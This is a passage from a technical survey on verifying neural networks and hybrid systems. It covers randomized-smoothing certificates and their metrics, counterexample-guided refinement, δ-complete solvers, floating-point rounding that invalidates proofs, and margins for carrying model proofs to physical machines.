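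Certified wrong answers are common even without an attacker. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the smoothed classifier with a diffusion model had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 68.4% of pictures, but only 51.6% were both certified and correct, so about one certificate in four belonged to a wrong answer. At a radius of 0.75 it was about one in five. Answers with a larger radius tended to be right more often, but this is only a statistical tendency among ordinary test pictures. The 0.1% error probability in the sampling is a minor concern compared with these rates of wrong answers.

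Researchers report certified accuracy on labelled data, which counts a certified prediction only if it is correct. A classifier that always predicts the same class would therefore score about 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

This reply works for certified accuracy at a fixed radius, but not for every measure that uses labels. Many papers report the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a constant classifier can make this average arbitrarily large, given enough samples. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, a constant classifier is right half the time with a radius of 3.8, so its average is 1.9. A classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every picture averages about 1.3, but its certified accuracy at a radius of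 1 is 100%, compared with 50% for the constant classifier.

Sun and colleagues also found that some training methods raise the average radius by improving on easy pictures while getting worse on hard ones. They recommend reporting how p_A is distributed over the test set.

Certified accuracy and a single certificate support different claims. A company deciding whether to deploy a classifier can use certified accuracy. The figure of 51.6% means that the classifier will correctly label about half of pictures like those in the test set, however an attacker alters them within a distance of 0.5. We can't tell from this figure which half, and it no longer holds if the attacker can choose which pictures to start from.

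An operator looking at one incoming picture has no label and can rely only on the certificate. If the radius is R, and nobody could have altered the picture by more than R, the operator can conclude that any manipulation left the answer unchanged, because the unaltered picture lies inside the certified ball. This is useful, but the certificate cannot establish that limit on the attacker, and the answer may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate does not show that an input is safe, but their argument does not undermine certified accuracy as a measure of the classifier.

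They also consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, so that certificates become "security theater". This is a prediction about users' behaviour, and they call for research on how users understand certificates. They add that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted people.

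The certificate's limit on changes to the input also has to match what an attacker can change, and certifying each part of an input separately does not certify the whole. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study safety filters that judge a picture together with its caption, since the two can be harmful together even when each is harmless alone. They show that an attacker who changes both can stay within the certified limit for each and still change the filter's verdict, so they derive a joint certificate.

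They also certify only the verdict "unsafe", since an attacker wants to get harmful material through. The filter can then block an input when the share of noisy copies that look unsafe exceeds a threshold τ well below one half. For changes to the picture alone, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where p_A is now the probability of "unsafe". With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. Lowering τ also makes the filter block more harmless material.

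## Telling a false alarm from a real failure

A relaxed check can fail in several ways. A solver returns δ-sat, a network verifier returns "unknown", or a computed set touches the unsafe region. None of these results proves that the original system can fail. To find out whether it can, the analyst can take four steps:

1. Run the candidate violation on the original system.
2. If the original does not fail there, refine the analysis where the excess came in.
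3. If the result is too close to call, try to prove that a true violation lies near the candidate.
4. If none of this settles the question within a reasonable limit, report "unknown".

### Running the candidate

For a neural network, the candidate is an input, so it can be checked with one run. For the two cancelling ReLU units, the linear relaxation allowed an output of −0.1 at x = 0, but the network outputs 0.4 there, so that candidate is spurious. If the network gives a forbidden output, the alarm is real, except in rare cases where the result depends on the hardware.

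A reachability tool usually reports an overlap between the reachable set and the unsafe region. If it has kept all the generators of its zonotopes, the analyst can pick a point in the overlap and find the coefficients that produce it, which determine a starting state and a series of disturbances to simulate. But an ordinary simulation has numerical errors, so one that only just enters the unsafe region doesn't prove that the system can fail. For a proof, the analyst can rerun the reachability tool from that single starting state with those disturbances. If the new, much smaller set lies entirely inside the unsafe region at some moment, the system can fail.

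An alarm may be correct even if its candidate is spurious, because a real violation may lie nearby. It is therefore worth running an ordinary optimiser from the candidate to search the area around it.

### The refinement loop

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) automates the first two steps. Clarke and colleagues developed it for models that group many states into one to save work. The computer checks the simplified model and tests any counterexample on the original. If the counterexample is spurious, the computer uses it to decide which groups to split, then repeats the process on the refined model.

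Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and every odd number is unsafe. A model that puts all numbers in one group gives a false alarm. A single split into even and odd numbers proves safety, because adding 2 to an even number never gives an odd one. But if we split off individual numbers (0, then 2, then 4), we never get a proof, because the remaining group always contains both even and odd numbers.

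The choice of refinement matters just as much for continuous systems. If the excess comes from a tolerance, the analyst needs a smaller δ. If it comes from curved motion over a large set, smaller starting sets help. If it comes from wrapping, the analyst needs a richer set shape.

The loop that trains neural Lyapunov functions is similar, except that it refines a proposed proof instead of the model. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) give an example with two state variables. The first two networks failed an exact check at different states, and the third passed everywhere within a radius of 100. They also found that adding only the state where a network failed to the training data often leads to a long series of failures close together, so they add random points around each one.

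Abate and colleagues cannot guarantee that their loop ends, and refinement in general has no such guarantee. An infinite system can produce new spurious counterexamples forever, as with the counter. A single round may also never finish, since Platzer and Clarke (2007) show that no algorithm can handle even one step of continuous motion in full generality.

### Proving that a violation exists

A loop can also run forever because the true answer lies exactly on the boundary. With δ = 10⁻⁹, δ-sat is a correct answer for both x² = 0 and x² + 10⁻¹² = 0, because at x = 0 both left-hand sides are within δ of zero. However, only x² = 0 has a solution. Halving δ ten times brings it just below 10⁻¹², and the solver must then return unsat for x² + 10⁻¹² = 0. For x² = 0 it returns δ-sat however small δ becomes, and the user cannot tell whether the next halving would change the answer.

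Confirming that a solution exists takes a different kind of test, the simplest of which is checking for a sign change. Since sin x is about −0.84 at x = −1 and 0.84 at x = 1, and sine is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. Interval arithmetic can confirm the two signs despite rounding. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, show that such a test also gives a margin by which the function can change and still have a zero. In this example, any continuous function within 0.84 of sine on the interval has a zero there too.

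The *interval Newton test* uses the slope of the function. For an interval with midpoint m, it computes

N = m − f(m)/F′,

where F′ is a range that contains every slope of f on the interval. If N lies inside the interval, there is exactly one solution, and if N lies entirely outside, there is none. For x² − 2 = 0 on [1, 2], the slopes run from 2 to 4, so N = 1.5 − 0.25/[2, 4], which is the interval from 1.375 to 1.4375. This proves that a solution exists and narrows down where it is. Neither test works for x² = 0, because x² is positive on both sides of its zero and its slope there is zero.

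For several equations at once, Franek and colleagues use the *topological degree*. For two equations f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 0 in two variables, this is the number of full turns the arrow (f₁, f₂) makes as one goes once around the edge of a region. If the number is not zero, the region contains a solution. For f₁ = x² − y² and f₂ = 2xy, the arrow turns twice, so a solution remains near the origin after any small change to the functions. Two older generalisations of the sign-change test, by Miranda and Borsuk, do not detect this solution.

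Safety formulas usually have more variables than equations because the starting state can vary. The analyst can fix the extra variables at the candidate solution's values and test whether the equations have a solution in the remaining variables. For x − y = 0, setting y = 0.5 leaves x − 0.5, which changes sign between x = 0 and x = 1, so a solution lies between them. Because the test does not give the solution's exact position, the formula's inequalities must hold throughout the region that contains it.

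δ-complete solvers do not include such tests. As Franek and colleagues point out, these solvers cannot even prove that x = 0 has a solution between −10 and 10, because they never use the fact that the functions are continuous.

### Robust and fragile instances

A formula is *robust* if there is some ε > 0 such that changing its functions by less than ε never changes whether it is true. Otherwise it is *fragile*. Franek and colleagues give the example of sin x = 0 on [−1, 1], which is true and robust. The equation sin x = 1 on [1, 2] is also true but fragile, because raising the 1 slightly leaves no solution.

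Robustness depends on how the formula is written. Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, warns against replacing f = 0 with the two inequalities f ≤ 0 and −f ≤ 0, because the two copies of f can then change independently, and a small change to each can remove the solution.

A class of problems is *quasi-decidable* if some procedure never gives a wrong answer and finishes on every robust instance, though it may run forever on fragile ones. Franek and colleagues prove quasi-decidability for systems with bounded variables, at least as many equations as variables, and any number of inequalities. Their procedure divides the permitted region into boxes and tries either to exclude every box or to confirm a solution with the degree test. If it can do neither, it halves the size of the boxes and tries again. They don't claim it is efficient. They also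 prove that no procedure that only evaluates the functions over boxes can do the same for every combination of equations and variables, so even a robust violation may go unconfirmed.

Franek and colleagues prove that when one of these formulas is false, it is always robustly false. A false formula here means that no violation exists, so only a real violation can be fragile. A safe system always has some margin, and a fine enough analysis will find it.

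This holds for formulas that cover a limited number of steps. Over unlimited time, a safe system can be fragile too. However, *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* (Ratschan, 2014) gives an algorithm that finishes on all robust instances for a very general class of systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. Ratschan argues that this covers the cases that matter in practice, since engineers usually design systems to withstand small changes. Damm, Pinto and Ratschan (2005) make the same argument for safety-critical control.

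The argument works well for a finished design with generous tolerances. It is weaker when the check is meant to find out whether the design has such tolerances, or when the controller came from training and nobody chose a margin. "Robust" also only requires a margin above zero, so a system with a margin of 10⁻¹² counts as robust even though the algorithm may take too long to be practical.

### Whether noise makes the problem easier

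*Analysis of hybrid systems* (Fränzle, 1999) argues that automatic verification is more feasible than the undecidability results suggest, because real systems are never free of noise. The paper's method fails only on systems whose safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Also ignoring noise effects of low probability makes safety fully decidable for the systems in the paper.

Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, show that allowing for imprecision does not always make reachability decidable. Earlier undecidability proofs encoded the run of a computer as one exact trajectory, which the slightest disturbance would spoil, so people conjectured that undecidability came from measuring time with infinite precision. Henzinger and Raskin instead encoded each run as a tube of neighbouring trajectories. They proved that no algorithm can decide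 reachability for all systems whose variables change at rates within fixed limits in each mode of operation, even if a mode counts as reachable only when a whole tube of trajectories leads to it.

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, trace the contrast to a small difference in definitions. Henzinger and Raskin's tubes leave out isolated trajectories, whereas the noise that Asarin and Bouajjani study adds new trajectories. For the exact systems in their paper, a program can confirm that a state is reachable by searching for a path to it, but it may search forever if there is none. With arbitrarily small noise, a program can confirm only that a state is unreachable. Noise alone does not guarantee an answer, but in a robust system the noise does not change which states are reachable, so running both programs side by side always produces one.

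Henzinger and Raskin's result allows the tubes to be arbitrarily thin. They note that many such problems become decidable if a smallest precision is fixed in advance. An analyst who can name the smallest disturbance that matters is therefore more likely to have a decidable problem than one who wants an answer for every disturbance above zero.

### Shrinking the tolerance for a system with modes

A *hybrid automaton* is a model with a finite number of modes, each with its own law of motion, and conditions for switching between them. *Relating Syntactic and Semantic Perturbations of Hybrid Automata* (Roohi, Prabhakar and Viswanathan, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, a small enough δ has only small effects over any fixed number of steps. For every ε > 0 and every number of steps k, there is a δ > 0 such that the original automaton can match each run of the δ-weakened automaton, up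 to k steps, with a run that stays within ε of it. This needs proof because even a tiny change to a switching condition can make an unreachable mode reachable.

If a design is safe for k steps, repeatedly halving δ will eventually prove that it is. This applies to dReach, a tool that uses δ-complete solving to check hybrid automata. It also applies to the checking step in a refinement loop, where halving δ will eventually make the solver return unsat for a spurious counterexample.

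The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, however small δ is, some point satisfies the weakened conditions but is at least ε away from every point that satisfies the original ones. Shrinking δ toward zero gives an infinite sequence of such points in a bounded region, so a subsequence converges. Because the functions are continuous, its limit satisfies the original conditions. But the limit must also be at least ε away from every point that satisfies them, including itself, which is impossible.

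The argument needs continuous functions, bounded variables, and conditions that use ≤ or ≥ rather than < or >. In an example with strict inequalities from Roohi and colleagues, two clocks x and y start together at 0, and the automaton can enter a second mode only when x < 2 and y > 2. The clocks are always equal, so it can never enter that mode. But loosening both conditions by any δ > 0 lets it switch when both clocks equal 2.

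The limit on the number of steps is also necessary. In another of their examples, an automaton alternates between two modes. It can enter an unsafe mode only after spending two uninterrupted time units in one of them, and under the exact conditions it must leave after one. With conditions loosened by δ, each visit can last at least δ longer than the one before. For δ = 0.001, the automaton can become unsafe within about 1,000 visits. A smaller δ only delays this, so no single δ is enough to prove safety for unlimited operation. If the real clocks can be off by δ, the alarm is justified.

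Roohi and colleagues give no way to calculate δ from ε, and they leave open whether one exists. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the halving takes. If the design is unsafe, the halving never ends, which is a reason to run simulations and existence tests alongside it.

### Reading an alarm that remains

An unresolved alarm may mean that the true margin is small, that the method is too loose, or that the analysis has not had enough computing time. To tell these apart, it helps to compare how the bounds change as the analysis gets finer with the worst behaviour that a search of the original system can find. Suppose a machine has to stay below 100 °C, and a tool computes an upper limit on its temperature:

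| Computed upper limits, from coarse to fine | Hottest simulation | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 104, 101 | 97 | Too little computing time | Refine again. If the improvement keeps halving, the next limit will be 99.5. |
| 112, 106, 103 | 99.9 | Small margin, or none | Try an existence test, or change the design. |
| 112, 106, 105.6, 105.5 | 91 | Loose method | Use a richer set shape or a different tool. |

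The true maximum lies between the hottest simulation and the lowest computed limit. A wide gap can also mean that the simulations missed the worst case, so a directed search is better than random runs. Some tools report only whether a given limit can be proved, but the analyst can get similar figures by testing a limit of 110, then 105, and so on.

A δ-sat answer is more informative than "unknown". The argument of Gao and colleagues implies that if δ matches a disturbance that could really occur, an analyst can stop there and report that the design lacks the required tolerance, even if the exact model is safe. An overlap between an enclosing set and the unsafe region does not support that conclusion, because the overlap may be an artefact of the set's shape.

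When the analyst stops without an answer, the report should give the smallest δ or finest division the analysis reached, the best bound it proved, and the worst behaviour anyone found in the original. Someone else can then judge whether more computing would help. Changing the system, for example by retraining a controller on whole sets of states, may be quicker.

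## Carrying a proof from exact arithmetic to the running program

Most of the proofs described so far concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The program in use calculates with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so it has to round after nearly every operation. The 64-bit format (double precision) has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The 32-bit format (single precision), the usual default in machine-learning software, has 24, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 2⁵³, the 64-bit format can represent only every second whole number, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, and the result of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ depends on the order of the steps. Results can also depend on the precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

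Each unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits such sums among many parallel workers. According to *TAO* (2025), results vary with the order of addition, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on two machines or in two runs on one machine.

Even tiny rounding differences can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of softsign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use as their non-linear step. In exact arithmetic, softsign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

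### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output of the exact network, and *practically sound* if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce on its hardware and software. Many verifiers round their own bounds outwards, but this makes them only theoretically sound. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound either, because the result is still a proof about the exact network.

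Suppose a program has to add 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. A verifier that adds from left to right cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so it encloses this number between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. After the subtraction, its range runs from 0 to 2, which contains both possible results. A verifier that subtracts first never rounds, so its range contains only 1. If the program adds from left to right, it outputs 0, which is outside that range.

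Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier adds in the same order as the program. If the order is unknown, the verifier can still get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest result, and a safe upper bound by using the order that gives the largest. But these orders are hard to find. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always work, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Zonotopes and linear relaxation have the same weakness.

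To test existing tools, they altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the numerical environment. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time instead of one, on the same graphics processor and software.

Each of the eight verifiers tested missed the problem in at least two of the altered networks, including two that every verifier missed. One of these two behaved normally in all eight environments tried, so its bad behaviour is possible but has not been observed. The other failed only at a precision that the verifier was not using. Running the verifier at the deployed network's precision is therefore a sensible precaution, though it does not solve the problem of order.

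### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding affects counterexamples as well as proofs. At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation on the organisers' machine and once also accepting counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of a violation.

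| Tool | Wrong answers, exact scoring | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Accepted proofs, exact scoring | Accepted proofs, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |

For each tool, the number of wrong answers rose by exactly as much as the number of accepted proofs fell, while the number of accepted counterexamples did not change. The tolerance had allowed near-misses to overturn "proved" answers.

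But a near-miss does not contradict a proof. If the property requires an output above zero, and the smallest possible output is 0.0000005, the property holds even though a near-miss exists. For a δ-complete solver, unsat and δ-sat would both be correct answers. Some near-misses may also be real violations that rounding on the organisers' machine concealed, so the higher counts do not measure how many proofs were wrong. SobolBox's answers are less trustworthy regardless of the counts, because they rest on sampling.

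Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers changed the rule for 2026. The input now has to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output misses its conditions by at most 0.0001 still earns full points but no longer counts against tools that answered "proved", so two opposite answers to the same question can both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment makes verdicts reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for other machines.

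### False certificates

Rounding can also make a certified radius too large. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the exact distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, moved inputs towards the boundary by the computed radius and then tried neighbouring floating-point values. For some linear classifiers of handwritten digits, they found changes within the computed radius that altered the predicted class for up to 23% of images.

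That figure depends on how they measured the change to the image. They had calculated its size in ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can underestimate it. When they used a guaranteed upper bound instead, the highest rate fell to 0.16%. For neural networks they report only results from the rounded calculation, which gave violations for 2.6% of the attacked images with the verifier β-CROWN and up to 21% with smoothing.

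Many of these errors are tiny, and one was in the 13th decimal place. Jin and colleagues show, however, that subtracting a fixed safety amount from every radius is not always enough, whatever the amount. The error depends on the data and the number of operations, and they could construct linear classifiers for which even subtracting 0.1 was too little.

Smoothing has a deeper problem, because its theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. When a computer adds noise to a number, the last digits of the result can reveal the original number. For two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by at most two brightness steps in any value, the chance that a noisy copy of one could also be a noisy copy of the other can be as low as one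 in five million. A base classifier that reacts to the last digits can then treat the two pictures quite differently, and samples around one give almost no information about the other.

In their simplest example, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, although a point 0.82 away gets a different answer. They also prove that a classifier can have 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, even though a change of size 1 or less alters its answer on every one. They did not find this behaviour in ordinary classifiers, but they worry about a dishonest company that knows which pictures a regulator will test.

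Their correction draws each noisy pixel value from a list of whole-number brightness levels, with accurately calculated probabilities, so the computer never adds rounded noise to the picture. In the simple example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is correct. On a standard network, certified accuracy hardly changes. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if all pictures share the same noise samples, and 31.7 seconds if each gets its own. Sharing does not make any single certificate less reliable, but one unlucky set of samples can affect many certificates.

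### Machine-verified certifiers

Some false certificates come from ordinary programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three flaws in an earlier program by Klas Leino and colleagues, which certifies answers using Lipschitz constants:

- A bug made the constants far too small for some networks with small weights. For one such network, the program reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that radius that altered the answer for 8,682 of the certified images.
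- The program certified any answer in which all classes had equal scores, whatever the radius.
- Rounding produced Lipschitz constants of zero for networks with very small weights, which makes any change to the input look harmless.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a mathematical specification. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. But its specification describes a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they acknowledge that this leaves a gap between the specification and the network as it runs in practice.

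Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic matters. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true radius, which might leave enough margin to absorb rounding errors. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii researchers normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none among the test images.

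The result was different for networks whose weights Murray had altered to magnify rounding errors. An altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, at least 24 of them falsely. For a CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The altered networks behave almost exactly like the originals in exact arithmetic, so the program cannot detect the change. The reliability of a certificate therefore depends partly on who supplied the weights.

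### Remedies and their costs

**A required output margin.** A proof carries over to the running program if its margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error. Murray applies this to Lipschitz certificates. The exact check requires the top class's lead m over each rival to be more than Lε, where L is the lead's Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius. The corrected check is

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

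Here E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E₂ is the largest anywhere in the ball. Increasing L would not account for these errors, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

E₁ and E₂ are calculated layer by layer through the network. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds some of its own. When n products are summed, the new error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for numbers very close to zero, regardless of the order in which they are added. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴, so for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the factor is about 0.02%. In 16-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor is about 350%, which makes the bound useless.

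The table shows the share of test images that Murray's method certifies for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the method also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure some of the errors instead of assuming their worst-case values.

| Network and radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
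| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is greatest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are very large compared with the radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the input. The method certifies nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii, and nothing on any network in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit limit is serious because specialised AI hardware may use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, as Manino and colleagues note. The method also does not cover hardware that merges operations in non-standard ways. A proof assistant has checked the theorems behind the method, but not the program that applies them.

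A certifier can widen its bounds to allow for its own rounding error. One way is to round every step of the calculation in the safe direction. When Jin and colleagues did this for randomly generated linear classifiers, their attack no longer succeeded on any of them. Widening the bounds can also be much faster than using exact fractions. Murray cut one preliminary calculation for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours with fractions to about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on the rounding error.

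Bounds that also cover the network's rounding must be wider, and they can become too wide to prove anything. Murray tested ERAN, a verifier that allows for rounding at each step of its analysis, in its 32-bit mode. It verified 90% of images as both correct and robust on the MNIST network, but at most 0.02% on each of four other networks.

**Fixed order and precision.** If the program always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order exactly. Szász and colleagues confirm that interval bounds are then practically sound, provided the verifier also uses the program's precision and rounding rules. The bounds need not allow for other orders, but *TAO* reports that making calculations reproducible slows them significantly and takes significant engineering work. The proof also applies only to that configuration, so a new software library or a change in the number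 of inputs processed together may require a new proof.

**Fixed-point arithmetic.** A network can store its numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total stays within the permitted range. Rounding then happens only at known places and by at most a known amount. However, the converted network is a new network that needs its own proof, and its coarser numbers may reduce its accuracy. Voráček and Hein also note that an existing smoothing method for integer-only networks does not cover transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

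In principle, a general software verifier could check the program's code directly, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Because about one verdict in five was wrong, these tools cannot yet replace the other remedies.

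## Carrying a proof from the mathematical model to the physical system

A proof about equations of motion applies only to a machine that obeys them exactly. No real machine does, so the model is a substitute for the machine. Roohi and colleagues list some common reasons for the mismatch: engineers estimate network delays from experiments, simplify the physics to keep the model manageable, and leave out delays in sensors and motors.

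A proof about the model also holds for the physical system if the system always stays within a distance η of some behaviour of the model and the proof's margin is greater than η. Suppose a proof shows that a model drone stays at least 0.5 metres from a wall. If the real drone never strays more than 0.3 metres from the model, it stays at least 0.2 metres from the wall. If it can stray by 0.6 metres, the proof does not rule out a collision.

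Whoever ran the verification tool can justify the margin of 0.5 metres by calculation. The 0.3 metres measures the effects of the motors, sensors and wind that the equations leave out, so it has to come from the people who built and tested the drone. Rounding errors in the controller's program also use up part of the 0.5-metre margin.

### How fast model error grows

Engineers can often say how wrong their equations are at any one moment, but the rule needs the error that has built up over time. Suppose the model is y′ = f(y) and the machine follows x′ = f(x) + e, where the error e is never larger than ε. Both start in the same state, and f is L-Lipschitz, so states a distance d apart change at rates that differ by at most Ld. The gap d between machine and model then grows at a rate of at most Ld + ε. Starting from zero, this gives

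d(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the guarantee lasts until e^t = 51, or about 3.9 time units. Because the bound on the gap grows exponentially, a model ten times as accurate extends the guarantee only to 6.2 time units. An error of 0.01 in measuring the starting state adds 0.01e^t to the bound and shortens the guarantee from 3.9 to 3.2 time units. The values of ε and L also have to hold everywhere the machine might go in that time, not just along the model's path.

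The gap stays much smaller in systems whose dynamics pull neighbouring trajectories together. If a gap d would shrink at a rate of at least cd without the modelling error, it never exceeds ε/c. For the cooling machine part described earlier, c is 1 and draughts change the rate by up to 0.1 degrees per minute, so a model that ignores them is never wrong by more than 0.1 degrees. The general formula, with L = 1, would allow an error of almost 15 degrees after five minutes.

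A good controller can produce this effect in a system that would be unstable without it. But even if the system eventually settles down, the gap may grow too large before it shrinks.

Neither bound covers systems that switch modes. If a ball stops a millimetre short of a table's edge in the model, a tiny error may send the real ball over the edge, and the two positions then differ by the height of the table. For such systems, the analyst has to include the error in the switching conditions and check both outcomes.

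### Two correct analyses of one pendulum

A small modelling choice can reverse a verification result. In the single-pendulum benchmark of ARCH-COMP 2026, the controller reads the pendulum's state every 0.05 seconds and holds the torque constant between readings. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum meets this requirement.

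The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse a controller that adjusts its torque continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that the pendulum does not meet the specification with such a controller. In a simulation from the largest permitted starting angle and speed, the pendulum has not reached the permitted range by 0.5 seconds.

Both results can be correct because they concern different equations. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and must be at most 0.6 after 0.5 seconds. The controller makes x fall at a rate equal to its latest reading of x. If it reads x continuously, x ends at e^(−0.5), about 0.607, which is too high. If it takes a reading every 0.05 seconds, each step multiplies x by 0.95, and after ten steps x is about 0.599, which is low enough. Between readings, x drops below the last reading, so the controller lowers x faster than it would with a current one. The pendulum probably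 benefits in a similar way.

The benchmark specifies sampled control, so the three proofs settle whether its system meets the specification. But the disagreement suggests that the margin is small. If a manufacturer fitted a faster processor that updated the torque every millisecond, the system would behave almost like the continuous one and could fail the specification, even though the change looks like an improvement. The same caution applies to immrax's successful proofs, such as the one for cruise control, because they assume a continuous controller.

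### Proving that two models stay close

When both systems have equations, a proof can supply η. Girard and Pappas (2007) define an *approximate simulation* in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*. It pairs the states of a detailed model with those of a simpler one, and the observed outputs of paired states must differ by at most η. Every starting state of the detailed model needs a partner among the starting states of the simple one, and whenever the detailed model moves, the simple one must be able to move to a partner of the new state. Every behaviour of the detailed model then always stays within η of some behaviour of the simple one.

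Infinitely many pairs can't be checked one by one, so Girard and Pappas use a *simulation function*. It gives each pair of states a number that is at least their current distance, and the simple model must always be able to move so that this number does not rise. For the cooling part with and without draughts, the larger of 0.1 and the current gap is such a function, because a gap above 0.1 shrinks and a smaller one never grows past 0.1. If both models start at the same temperature, η is 0.1.

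Girard and Pappas tested the idea on a system with 100 state variables, in which six combinations of the variables were unstable. A model of those six combinations took less than a second to analyse, but its error was larger than its distance from the unsafe region, so the analysis could not prove the full system safe. When the model also included the four stable combinations that decay most slowly, the analysis proved safety in about four seconds. Computing the reachable set of the full system took 51 seconds. The smaller model would have been enough for a system that stayed farther from the unsafe region.

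This method lets engineers test a machine against a detailed model and run the proof on a simpler one. It can't compare a model with the machine itself, because engineers don't have exact equations for the machine. The two errors add up, so if the machine stays within 0.2 of the detailed model, and the detailed model within 0.3 of the simple one, the proof needs a margin above 0.5.

### Margins for requirements about timing

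Many requirements specify when something has to happen, so the distance to an unsafe region is not enough. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give the example of a signal that has to rise above 10 within two time units whenever it drops below −10. They show two signals that meet this requirement, but one barely does, and a little noise makes it fail.

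A *robustness value* measures how much a signal can change before it might break the requirement. For a simple condition, such as "the temperature is below 100", the value at each moment is the distance to the limit, with a minus sign if the condition fails. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period and "eventually" the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher.

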